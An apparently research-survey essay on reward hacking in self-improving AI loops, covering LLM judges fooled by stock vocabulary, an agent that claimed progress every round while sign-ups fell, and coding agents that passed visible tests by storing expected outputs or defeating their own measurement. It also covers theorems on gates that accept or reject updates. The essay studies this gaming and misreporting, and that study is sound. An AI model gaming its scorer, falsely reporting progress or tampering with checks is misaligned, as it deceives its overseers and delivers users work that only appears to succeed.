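*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from production systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's prompt. Most of these systems did contract review. In the compliance tests, an agent decided whether a clause broke a rule, quoted the offending text and explained the problem. A judge model then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The agent's rationale alignment was the share of its explanations that passed.

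This judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizing model changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. Rationale alignment rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. Reviewers who understand a defect tend to use the standard terms for it, but using the terms does not help an agent find defects. (Exploiting a judge in this way can also count as adversarial failure.)

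The size of the jump is hard to interpret. The compliance test sets have at most 19 cases each, and in a set that small, 23.1 percent can only be 3 out of 13. Since 80.0 percent of 13 is not a whole number, the two figures must either cover different sets of explanations or pool several test sets. The pass rates also come from single runs on internal systems that outsiders cannot check.

The starting figure may also have been too low. Wahi describes a case where the agent and the human reviewer objected to the same clause for different reasons, and the judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing. If that happened often, the true share of sound explanations could be closer to 80 percent than to 23 percent. Even so, the agent had not become better at finding defects, so the loop was wrong to record the rise as an improvement.

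In Wahi's code-review tests, a judge rewarded good style in seriously defective programs. One program allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program had passwords in its code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and described the error handling as defensive.

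### Agents that report progress every time

An agent working on a long project produces plans, analyses and edits, which usually accompany progress. Park and Choi call a loop a "progress mirage" if it accepts such work as progress while the outcome it should improve stagnates or gets worse. In an experiment published in July 2026, they gave an agent six rounds to increase sign-ups on a small website. A simulator calculated the sign-ups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, page size, number of steps and text length. The agent had no access to the simulator.

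They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first accepted the agent's own report. The second asked a stronger model, which saw the complete files, each change and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up figures. The third accepted a change only if the simulator showed more sign-ups. Each method had three runs with a total of 18 proposed changes, 8 of which increased sign-ups. The site started with about 33 sign-ups.

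| What decides | Helpful changes accepted | Other changes accepted | Sign-ups at the peak | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 5 of 8 | 4 of 10 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, so its reports contained no information about which changes worked. In one run, it raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing two steps, adding a clear button and a better headline, and removing a verification step. It then added claims that the site was popular, an email field and a customer testimonial. Each addition lowered sign-ups slightly, to 91 by the end of the run. Adding these features looks sensible because successful websites often have them.

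The stronger model did only a little better than chance. Accepting nine of the 18 changes at random would have picked at least five of the eight helpful ones about a third of the time. Its instructions included a warning that decorative additions can make a page heavier and put people off. Park and Choi conclude that the judge lacked information about what raises sign-ups, rather than the ability to use it.

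A second task supports this conclusion. It had five requirements for success that anyone could check in the files, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge accepted every useful change and no useless ones. The agent's own reports were no better than before, and half of the changes accepted because of them achieved nothing.

The simulator's perfect record is true by definition, because the same figures determined which changes were accepted and which counted as helpful. Its formula also let testimonials and similar additions help only through the four properties. Park and Choi reply that plausible ideas often fail in real website experiments, by some reports about two-thirds of them. That makes the direction of the result believable, but the size of the gap depends on the weights they chose, and the experiment covers one agent and three runs per method.

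A real web service whose agent judged its own work for about six weeks prompted this research. The loop accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After an outside check began to reject rounds without real results, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. There was no comparison group, so other causes are possible.

### Correcting for length, adding judges and scoring outcomes

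The simplest remedy for padding is to subtract the effect of length from the score. In the example at the start of this section, deducting 5 points per 100 words would remove the reward for padding. But that judge measured only length, so every answer would then get the same score. The correction is useful only if the judge's score also reflects how much information an answer contains.

Designers can estimate how much to deduct for length by adding filler to answers and measuring the change in score. If 100 words of filler raise a judge's score by 2 points, they should deduct 2, even if natural answers with 100 more words score 5 points higher. Deducting 5 would penalize informative answers for being long, and the system would learn to leave out useful material. The deduction corrects only for length. In Wahi's contract system, the optimizing model raised the score through vocabulary, and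 a length correction would barely affect that increase.

Using a separate model as judge prevents a model from directly favoring its own text, but different models can share other biases. Gehrmann tested whether models could tell if a source article supports a summary, and they matched the human labels 70 to 74 percent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, two judges that are each right 72 percent of the time would agree on about 60 percent of the summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, two of the strongest models, agreed on 89 percent. If each is right 72 percent of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 80 percent of the time. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since human raters agreed with one another on only 73 percent of the summaries.

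In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi likewise warns that a panel of judges can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases. New test cases scored by the same panel would not reveal such a preference.

Rewriting the judge's instructions did not help much either. In the code-review tests, Wahi revised them in four rounds without increasing the judge's agreement with the reference scores. Agreement rose only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, which brought exact matches to 28 of 54, up from 23 in the previous round and 25 at the start. This gain is small and comes from single runs, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

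Measuring the outcome avoids guessing which features produce it. In Park and Choi's experiment, the benefit did not seem to depend on giving the agent detailed results. The final count averaged 110 sign-ups when they told the agent only whether each change had passed, and 113 when it also saw the figures. With three runs each, this difference is too small to interpret.

Even a measured outcome can be the wrong one to optimize. In one run, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and sign-ups rose by 7. The judge model rejected the change because it would add unverified users. The experiment's scoring treated this rejection as an error, though the owner of a real website might well have rejected the change too. Counting only users who are still active after a month would make the score harder to raise this way, but the loop would have to wait a month for each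 result.

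## Adversarial failure: systems that work on the scorer instead of the task

Adversarial failure occurs when an agent whose goal differs from the designers' makes the score stop tracking what the designers want. An agent here is anything that pursues a goal, such as a person, a company or a coding system. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a different goal and acts on what it knows about how the designers will select. In a cobra effect, the designers create the conflict by rewarding the metric, so the agent pursues a high metric in addition to its earlier goals.

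Adversarial misalignment can work without any tampering. In one model, the score is U = V + X, and the agent cares about another quantity, W. The agent submits only candidates for which the product W · X is high. Suppose for simplicity that W and X are each +1 or −1, independently of each other and of V. The agent then submits candidates in which both are +1 or both are −1. W averages zero among these, so the agent gains only when the scorer selects from them. The scorer favours candidates with X = +1, and all of those have W = +1. A system that proposes its own training examples or code changes could steer a self-improvement loop in this way.

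Most self-improvement loops look more like the cobra effect, because the loop rewards U. It can be unclear, though, who the adversary is. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. This is a causal failure if the teacher uses the grades to improve learning, and an adversarial one if the school uses them to judge the teacher. A model that both does the work and scores it has both roles. Pu and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which tests that a system wrote for itself rewarded behaviour that failed in real use.

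### Blind search and knowledge of the scorer

A loop can exploit a flaw in its scorer without having a goal or knowing how the scorer works. Suppose a loop makes random edits to a program and keeps the fastest version, and one edit in a thousand breaks the timer so that the program appears to finish instantly. The loop has about a 10 percent chance of finding such an edit in 100 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 1,000. Once it finds one, it keeps it, because no correctly timed version scores higher. Strictly speaking, this is not adversarial failure, since nothing in the loop has a goal that conflicts with the designers'.

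A language model can also exploit the same flaw by reading the test file, working out what the tests check, and writing a program that does only that. Such a model represents the scorer, meaning that it contains information about how the scoring works and uses it to choose what to do. A flaw's rarity gives some protection against blind search but little against a model that can look for flaws. Such a model may also find another flaw soon after the designers repair the first.

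Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort exploits by what they act on. A system may exaggerate surface features such as length, take shortcuts in its reasoning, exploit a judge's blind spots, or alter the tests and logs people use to observe it. The paper suggests that models move towards the last two as they become more capable and learn to distinguish the evaluator from the task. But an exploit's target isn't enough to tell us how the system found it. A random edit can delete a line of logging code, and a model can deliberately pad its answers because the judge favours long ones.

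The timing of an exploit is a better clue to whether a system represents the scorer. Blind search needs scores before it can favour an exploit, while a model that represents the scorer can use an exploit on its first attempt. An exploit on the first attempt is still not conclusive, because the model may be repeating a habit from earlier training on similar tests.

A stronger test would change what the model believes about the scorer without changing the scorer. For instance, a tester could tell the model in half of the runs that the hidden tests include negative numbers. If its programs handle negative numbers only in those runs, even though the task always required it, its beliefs about the scorer are guiding its work. A blind search would behave the same in both halves because the scores would be the same.

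Records of a model's actions also help, especially if they show it opening the scoring code or computing the expected outputs in advance. Its written reasoning is weaker evidence, since a model can leave out or misstate the reasons for what it does. An increase in exploits as the search gets longer does not distinguish the two cases, because blind search would produce it too.

### Faster kernels that do not speed up training

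*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how often the score improved while the true objective did not. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint this earlier paper of theirs as an appendix to *SpecBench*, but its experiments are separate from those on SpecBench itself. Despite the title, the agents edited other programs, not their own code, though they worked in the same kind of loop, with 100 steps per run.

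The researchers tested three language models, Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5, on two sets of tasks. In the 43 tasks from KernelBench, the models had to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. U was the kernel's speedup when it ran alone, and V was the speed of training a whole model with the new kernel in place. A kernel can do well on U but be useless for V if, for example, it leaves out the gradient calculation that training requires or works for only a few input sizes. The other ten tasks were hard scheduling and packing problems from ALE-Bench, where U was a program's score on a few visible cases and V was its score on the full hidden set.

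The study counted a run as reward hacking if U improved and V did not. By this definition, reward hacking occurred in 73.8 percent of the KernelBench runs and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench runs. These figures combine five versions of the agent, four of which sometimes reviewed their own work for signs of hacking. For the version without reviews, the rates were 78.5 percent on KernelBench and 44.1 percent on ALE-Bench.

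The paper also reports an increase on KernelBench from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The abstract describes these figures as the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as the gap between the success rates on U and V. That gap is smaller than the hacking rate if some kernels speed up training without doing better alone. The main text's description is easier to reconcile with the overall rate of 73.8 percent, since all the runs lasted 100 steps. Under either description, U and V diverged more as the search continued.

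The definition also covers legitimate work. If an operation takes 2 percent of training time, a valid kernel that runs twice as fast makes training only about 1 percent faster. Random variation in the timing could easily hide that gain, and the run would then count as reward hacking. On ALE-Bench, picking the program with the best score on a few visible cases produces an ordinary winner's curse. The study is therefore good evidence that scores often rose without real progress, but it does not show how often an agent was working on the scorer.

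The reviews had inconsistent effects. In each review, the model checked the history of its edits and scores for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. If it reported any, later prompts included that warning. The table shows the percentage of runs classified as reward hacking.

| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10 percent of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
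| After 15 percent of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20 percent of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15 percent of steps would help when reviewing 10 or 20 percent does not, so the KernelBench result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Reviewing each new best score coincided with the least hacking on KernelBench and the most on ALE-Bench, but with only ten ALE-Bench problems, differences of a few points on that benchmark mean little.

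### SpecBench: passing the tests without building the system

SpecBench itself has 30 tasks, each of which is to build a complete piece of software, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. The visible tests check features one at a time, while hidden tests check combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test might need all three in a single query. The measure of reward hacking is the difference

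Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

For every task, the researchers have a reference program that passes both sets, so a gap of zero is achievable.

They ran three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and used several different models with OpenCode. Nearly all combinations passed almost all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Larger projects tended to have larger gaps between visible and hidden test results. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide, however, as it accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

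In the most extreme case, Codex had to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program, AIDE, chose the table because it had the higher visible score, which raised U by 44 points and lowered V by 43.

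This run combined both routes to an exploit. The model almost certainly used information about the scorer, because storing the outputs of exactly the programs in the test set makes sense only if one knows what the tests check. AIDE had no such information and kept the candidate with the best score. The test results don't show whether the model also understood that the user would not want such a compiler.

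Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not use columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues say this failure was not deliberate, but it still counts towards their measure, so a large gap between visible and hidden test scores can come from unfinished work that the visible tests miss.

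Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to get worse as models improve, but on SpecBench, models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps. Both may be right. Stronger models are better at making features work together, which reduces the most common kind of failure, so gaps could shrink overall even if deliberate exploits became more common.

The gap between visible and hidden test scores can also reflect requirements that the visible tests omit. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, with a different set of tests to guide development. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that it compiled instead of rejecting. It passed over 97 percent of the tests on valid programs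 that combined several features. Nobody had tested the compiler on invalid programs during development, so the result is better evidence that the tests were incomplete than that the model exploited them.

Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones had mixed results. On the database task, adding tests of combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points. But that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points, so the change amounts to about three tests. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often became worse.

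### An agent that defeated its own measurement

The coding agents in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' (2025) *Darwin Gödel Machine* rewrite themselves, whereas the agents in the previous two studies wrote programs for others to use. An exploit can therefore become part of the system that makes the next change. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its code only after proving the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on a coding benchmark instead.

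The system starts with one agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, with higher-scoring agents more likely to be chosen. That agent examines logs of its benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, with the same underlying language model, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent.

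Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which an agent raised a score by defeating the measurement instead of solving the problem it was meant to detect. This happened more often when the agents could see the checks. This is some evidence that agents used what they learned about the scorer, because a blind search would not benefit from reading the checks. However, hiding the checks may also have protected them from accidental edits, so the comparison is not decisive.

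Later versions can inherit an exploit, as they inherited the insecure instruction in Hyperagents. With an exploit, the false score also gives the version that uses it more descendants. Zhang and colleagues assume that a version that performs better on the benchmark is also better at modifying code, which is true when the gains are genuine but not when they come from an exploit.

Cheating can also make progress hard to measure. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. According to R&D World, METR estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks lasting 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if cheating attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but it considered none of these figures robust.

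### A lineage in which reward hacking fell

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that reward hacking became less common as their self-improving system, AIDE², produced successive versions of a research agent. In the system's inner loop, the research agent improves programs for machine learning and other optimization tasks, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on private data that the research agent never sees.

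In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then ran a four-step test to measure reward hacking on GPU kernels, which were not among the tasks used to select rewrites.

1. An agent had 20 steps to speed up a kernel and saw only how fast the kernel ran alone.
2. The researchers put the finished kernel into a program that trains a small language or image model.
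3. They measured the speedup in training and averaged both speedups over three runs.
4. They counted reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast alone, and either less than half of that speedup survived in training or the kernel crashed there.

They did this for 38 pairs, each made up of a kernel and a training program. The initial agent's rate was 55 percent (21 pairs). It fell to 39 percent (15 pairs) for the version accepted at step 47 and to 32 percent (12 pairs) for the final version, accepted at step 85. An agent that the same company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39 percent.

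This is substantial evidence of a change in behaviour. Every agent used the same language model and had the same number of steps, so neither a better model nor a longer search can explain the change. The fall from 21 to 12 would be about twice its standard error if the pairs were independent, but they may not be fully independent, because the same kernel can appear in more than one training program. The final agent's lead of three pairs over the human-built one could easily be due to chance.

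The rates cannot be compared with the earlier study's KernelBench rates, because that study used other models, 100 steps and a different definition. The new definition may also wrongly count some legitimate kernels, again because a kernel for a minor operation can do little for training speed. That would inflate the rates of all four agents but would not obviously produce a decline.

Srikanth and colleagues say the rates do not show which rewrites caused the decline. They suggest some safeguards in the final agent may have contributed. One is a reminder, added to every coding prompt, that the model will be scored on private data and should prefer robust solutions. Another makes the model try again if it returns almost no code. A third safeguard, meant to avoid picking solutions that scored well by luck, is an unlikely cause because it never changed which solution the agent picked in the held-out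 runs.

The instruction seems the most plausible of these explanations, though changes to the search method could also have helped. Adding the instruction to the initial agent and removing it from the final one would test this directly. If the instruction is the cause, the decline is partly a response to what the model had read about its scorer, and might not continue where the model believes only the public score counts.

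The loop never explicitly optimized for less reward hacking, as Srikanth and colleagues emphasize, but it did optimize for something closely related. It selected agents by their private scores, so an agent that improved only the public score on its tasks gained nothing in the outer loop. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score and lost on the private one. In the earlier kernel study, by contrast, the search selected programs by the public score alone. Repeating the AIDE² run with public scores in the outer loop would show whether selection on private scores caused the difference.

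It is also unclear how far the result extends. The kernel test stopped after 20 steps, while in the earlier study the gap between U and V kept widening up to step 100. The measurements follow only one lineage, although two other completed runs also produced accepted rewrites.

The final agent also included a patch for a fault in its own evaluation. On one task, a single failed test case made the private scoring program crash on every case, and the patch prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair probably also raised the agent's score, so the system did not have to choose between a sound test and a higher score. The patch also shows that a rewrite could change how the private evaluation ran, which is the kind of access an exploit would need.

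## What an automatic accept-or-reject check can guarantee

The gate in AIDE² could have wrongly accepted a rewrite that did not improve the research agent, or wrongly rejected one that did. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can avoid both mistakes on every possible proposal. A gate with a time limit and a finite list of proposals can avoid both, but only as measured by a time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls.

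In this setup, an agent is a program made up of a model's weights and the code that runs them. The current agent is p, and a proposed replacement is q. An agent can do anything a computer program can, including run forever without giving an answer.

Every agent has a true score J, which corresponds to the true objective V, and agent q is an improvement on agent p if J(q) > J(p). J may be uncomputable, meaning that no program can compute the score of every agent. The gate must be computable, which means that for any p and q it must eventually stop and output "accept" or "reject", as a test suite or an automatic code reviewer does.

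A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, soundness by rejecting everything and completeness by accepting everything, but achieving both is difficult.

### A program that defeats any gate

The proof can use a simple score J, which is 1 if an agent halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let the current agent p always output 0, so that J(p) = 0, and suppose that a sound and complete gate exists. The candidate q works as follows.

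1. It runs the gate on the question of whether q should replace p.
2. If the gate's output is "accept", q outputs 0.
3. If the gate's output is "reject", q outputs 1.

The gate always halts, so q does too. If the gate accepts q, q scores 0, which is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement and is not complete.

To run the gate on itself, the program q needs a copy of its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that there are programs that can obtain and use their own code.

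The same argument applies to more realistic scores, such as the success rate on a set of tasks. It requires only that the score J depends on an agent's outputs and not on how its code is written, and that one program scores higher than another. The candidate then imitates the worse program if the gate accepts the candidate, and the better program if the gate rejects it.

### Searching, randomness and secrecy

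A self-improvement loop could work without a correct verdict on every candidate if it had a search procedure that returns one improvement from any list of proposals that contains any. Moser and colleagues show that any such procedure fails on some list, even when it can read the code of the program that generates the list. The generator puts one special candidate at the top and fills the rest of the list with copies of the current agent. The special candidate runs the search procedure on this same list. If the procedure returns the special candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the procedure returns anything else, or nothing, the candidate outputs 1, and the procedure has missed the only improvement on the list.

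Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the right verdict on every pair of agents with a probability of at least two-thirds. If it halts for every sequence of tosses, each pair has only finitely many possible sequences. A deterministic program could work through them all, add up the probability of "accept", and accept the candidate if the total is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which the theorem rules out.

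Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write the candidate that defeats the gate, but that candidate still exists. The protection may also weaken over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. A gate that stores earlier proposals has a similar problem, since for every state of its memory, some candidate defeats it.

The theorem covers only computable procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that relies on a person's judgment. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop. This doesn't show that people judge updates well. A tired reviewer can make both kinds of mistake, and a candidate that could predict the reviewer's verdict could use the same trick.

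### What a time limit restores

The guarantee holds again if the gate uses a time-limited score, J_T, which is 1 only if the agent outputs 1 within T steps. The gate must also check only the first B proposals and limit the time for generating each one. It runs the current agent and then each proposal for up to T steps, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the current agent. Checking takes at most about (B + 1) · T steps, so it always ends. The gate is sound for J_T, and complete in the sense that it finds an improvement whenever the first B proposals include one and the generator stays within its time limit.

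The self-referential candidate fails here because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than the allowed T steps, so the candidate scores 0. The limits can differ between proposals, as long as the gate can compute them before it starts checking.

With a single task, an accepted update can never lower the true score, because an agent that outputs 1 within T steps also outputs 1 when it has unlimited time. The update may still achieve nothing if the current agent was already right but slow. With several tasks, however, an accepted update can lower the true score.

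### Five accepted updates that make an agent worse

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. Its true score is the number it eventually solves, and its time-limited score, the proxy U, is the number it solves within the limit. The initial agent solves all ten but takes slightly too long on each. Every update makes the agent fast enough on one task and wrong on another.

| Accepted updates | Correct in time (time-limited score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
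|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the time-limited score accepts all five updates. The example has no adversary, and no candidate refers to itself. The time-limited score counts both slow correct answers and wrong answers as failures, so it doesn't change when a wrong answer replaces a slow correct one. Of the four forms of Goodhart's law, this is closest to the causal one, because the updates raise the score by making answers faster, which doesn't make them correct. Re-evaluating with a larger time limit would reveal the loss of correct answers, and Moser and colleagues recommend doing this from time to time.

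With ten tasks, at most five updates of this kind can happen in a row. The time-limited score can never exceed the true score, because any task solved in time is also solved. After five updates both scores are 5, so the time-limited score could rise further only if the true score rose too. The true score can fall faster, though. The gate would accept a single update that made the initial agent fast on one task and wrong on the other nine, which would raise the time-limited score from 0 to 1 and cut the true score from 10 to 1.

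The true score is always at least as high as the time-limited score, but only because a time limit never causes a wrong answer to be marked correct. Many other proxies, including the majority-vote reward, do give credit for wrong answers.

### How much the theorems matter in practice

The impossibility theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every gate fails on some candidate, but it does not establish how often a real loop would produce one. A coding agent trying to fix a bug is unlikely to write a program that runs its own reviewer and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for.

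Moser and colleagues present this candidate as the formal counterpart of systems that exploit their evaluators, but the comparison is loose. Agents have exploited their tests, but the C compiler that looked up stored outputs passed because the visible tests checked too little. Its behaviour did not depend on the verdict, and better tests would have caught it, whereas no improvement to the tests would remove the failure in the theorem.

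Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the proof uses classical tools. For a gate that judges single candidates, they call the theorem close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. The paper is a recent preprint, but its theorems on gates, searching and time limits come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. This makes a logical error unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model fits real systems.

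Researchers disagree about how widely Rice's theorem applies. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use it to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and that designers should build systems that are certain to halt. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether a machine has a given trait. Whether this is possible depends on the trait. Rice's theorem does not apply to J_T, for instance, because two programs with the same outputs but different speeds can have different scores.

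If every candidate were guaranteed to halt, a gate could run each one to completion on a fixed set of tasks and measure its true score on those tasks. But no finite number of runs can establish that an agent is right on every possible input.

Real loops already have timeouts and finite lists of proposals, so the ten-task example applies to them better than the impossibility theorem does. Whether the drift counts as a failure depends on what the designers want. If slow answers are worthless to them, the time-limited score is close to their true objective, and the updates in the table are real improvements.

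### Accepting only proven improvements

A gate can also be sound without being complete. The classic design is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it as a program with one part that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. Its designers supply axioms about the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and the utility. The utility is a formal measure of expected future reward that accounts for the resources used in computing. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now gives a higher utility than continuing with the old code.

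Because continuing with the old code includes searching for other rewrites, the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. However, the proof only concerns U, the utility as the designers wrote it down. If U is a proxy, the machine will prove that its rewrites raise U, but those rewrites may still lower V.

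The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove is one, either because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time or memory. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every update the gate would accept by generating all possible proofs, but no computer can list all real improvements, because recognizing one may require knowing that the current agent will never halt. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could add them to the gate's list and get a complete one, which is impossible.

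For the simple score in the impossibility proof, these misses occur only when the current agent runs forever. If it halts with the wrong answer, a record of one run of each agent proves that the new one is better. With a more demanding objective, such as a correct answer to every input, the gate would also miss improvements when the current agent halts.

Schmidhuber considers the infinite cases behind Rice's theorem irrelevant to a machine with a limited lifetime. He argues that some useful proofs may be easy, such as a proof that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time needed to change it. Proofs about language-model agents look much harder. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, give the example of a new testing tool that may confuse a coding agent if the tool was designed for a different set-up, even though adding it seems bound to help.

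Proof-based agents can also have trouble approving their own successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent, very similar to a Gödel machine, that departs from a default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To show that a small rewrite that leaves its proof system unchanged will act well, the agent must prove that whatever the new version proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system cannot establish this about itself in general, so the agent cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite. If the designers add the missing assumption as an axiom, the system becomes inconsistent and can "prove" that a terrible rewrite is safe.

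One partial solution gives each version a slightly weaker proof system than the last, so that the older version can verify the newer one. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. A more promising solution allows unlimited rewrites but covers only certain properties, such as not causing a disaster before a given time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents would keep their properties across rewrites.

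### Accepting a small risk of error

Most gates in use accept a change when the evidence for it is good enough, so they sometimes accept a bad one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and, like REUSE, spreads a fixed error budget over the whole run. Its demonstration on an image dataset had only two attempts. The gate accepted one and rejected the other, which shows how the procedure works but not how often it makes mistakes.

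Keeping the error rate very low for a long time can be expensive. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, considers a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe from measurements that overlap between the two groups. If the measurements follow normal distributions with equal spread, and their means are Δ standard deviations apart, then a gate that accepts a share δ of unsafe changes can accept at most this share of safe ones:

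Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ).

With Δ = 1, a gate that accepts one unsafe change in a million can accept only about 87 safe changes in a million. If it accepts one unsafe change in 10,000, it can accept about 0.3 percent of safe changes. Better measurements help far more. If they raise Δ to 3, a gate that still accepts only one unsafe change in a million could accept about 4 percent of safe changes.

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts only changes too small to cause harm. If the system's behaviour is a distance m from the unsafe region, and a change of size s in the weights can shift that behaviour by at most L · s, then every change smaller than m/L is safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, such a gate accepted 35 percent of the safe changes. Its guarantee against accepting unsafe changes relied on an estimate of L, and Scrivens obtained a guarantee without such an estimate only for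 systems with at most 17,408 adjustable weights. The gate checks only whether a change is safe, so the loop still needs a score to decide whether the change is an improvement.

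## Filtering self-generated training data

A filter accepts or rejects individual training examples, just as a gate accepts or rejects a whole new version of a system. The filter lets the program discard bad outputs before the model learns from them. Many self-improvement loops use a filter because a model that keeps training on everything it writes tends to get worse.

### Training on unfiltered output

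Shumailov and colleagues (2024) observed this damage, known as model collapse, in simple statistical models, image generators and a language model. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) summarizes it as two stages, in which errors first accumulate and the models drift from the original data, and rare patterns later disappear for good.

Rare patterns are the most vulnerable because a sample is more likely to miss them. Suppose a pattern appears in 1 percent of a model's outputs and the next model trains on 100 of them. The probability that none of the 100 contains the pattern is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and in that case the next model cannot learn it. A pattern that appears in 10 percent of outputs would be missing only about 3 times in 100,000.

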